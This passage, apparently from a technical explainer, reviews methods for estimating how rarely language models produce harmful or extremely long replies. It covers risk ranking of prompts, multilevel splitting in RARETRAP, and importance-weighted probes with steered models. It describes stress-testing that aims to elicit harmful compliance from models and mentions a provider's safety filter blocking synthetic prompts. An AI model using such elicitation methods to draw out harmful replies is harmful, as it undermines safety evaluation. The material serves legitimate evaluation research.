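The claim of 30 times fewer replies, or rollouts, is about how well the method ranks prompts by risk. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that produced no compliance in 100 replies and split them into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 replies. They then used AUROC to measure how well the estimates separated the groups. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so the result shows that the method can identify riskier prompts, but not how accurate the estimated probabilities are.

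Their method also outperformed importance sampling, but that comparison sampled directly from the variant without tuning it, rather than using the optimized sampler of Angell and colleagues. The evidence comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight-line relationship may fail elsewhere.

### When the reply itself provides a score

A sampler does not need internal signals when a behavior is easy to grade by severity. RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, applies multilevel splitting to the length or repetitiveness of a reply. To estimate the chance that a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would reach 20,000 tokens, the method set intermediate levels at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About one sample in ten passed each level, and 33.5% of those at the last stage reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1³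 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 model calls. At that rate, direct sampling with the same number of calls would have produced only about one such reply.

Eshra and colleagues begin each test with 200 ordinary samples and stop if at least 20 show the behavior, so the minimum of 200 calls they report applies only when the behavior is common. Of 40 tests on open-weight models, 16 stopped at this stage. The other 24 used splitting and took between 1,900 and 3,700 calls.

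The method agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared them. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons, and note that tied scores can bias the results.

The rates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts. To create a prompt, RARETRAP draws a vector of 200 random numbers, maps it to 40 points in the space that a small language model uses to represent tokens, and takes the token nearest to each point. These prompts probably look little like what users write. Claude's provider blocked 73% of them with a safety filter.

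The estimates also depend on the choice of small model. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 55% with prompts built from its own token representations, but 0.9% with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues therefore say the rates are controlled measurements for comparing models, not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment.

Length works well as a guide because an 8,000-token reply is plausibly a step toward a 20,000-token one. A refusal usually doesn't show how close the model came to complying, so internal signals are more likely to be useful for behaviors of this kind.

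### Rates over prompts and rates over replies

RARETRAP estimates the fraction of prompts that produce a long reply. The tests on open-weight models run at temperature 0, so each prompt has only one possible reply. The other four methods above keep the prompt fixed and estimate its elicitation probability.

The two quantities can differ greatly even when the overall behavior rate is the same. Suppose 1 in 1,000 queries always produces a harmful reply and the others never do. The behavior rate is 1 in 1,000, but repeatedly sampling a typical query would produce no harmful replies. If instead every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, the behavior rate is the same, but a test that takes only the most likely reply to each query might find no harmful replies.

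To estimate the behavior rate, an evaluator can use a probe to select queries and a steered model to write one reply to each. Each sample's total weight is the query's weight times the reply's weight. Suppose queries with high probe scores make up 1 in 1,000 queries in real traffic but half of a 10,000-query sample, so each has a weight of 0.002. If 300 of the steered replies to these queries are harmful, and each reply has a weight of 0.0005, then each harmful sample has a total weight of 0.000001. Together they add 300 × 0.000001/10,000, or 3 in 100 million, to the estimated behavior rate.

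The combined method can miss harm if the probe gives dangerous queries low scores or if the steered model rarely writes the most common kind of harmful reply. As a related step for future work, Angell and colleagues suggest simulating ordinary user prompts and estimating how often a model misbehaves on them.
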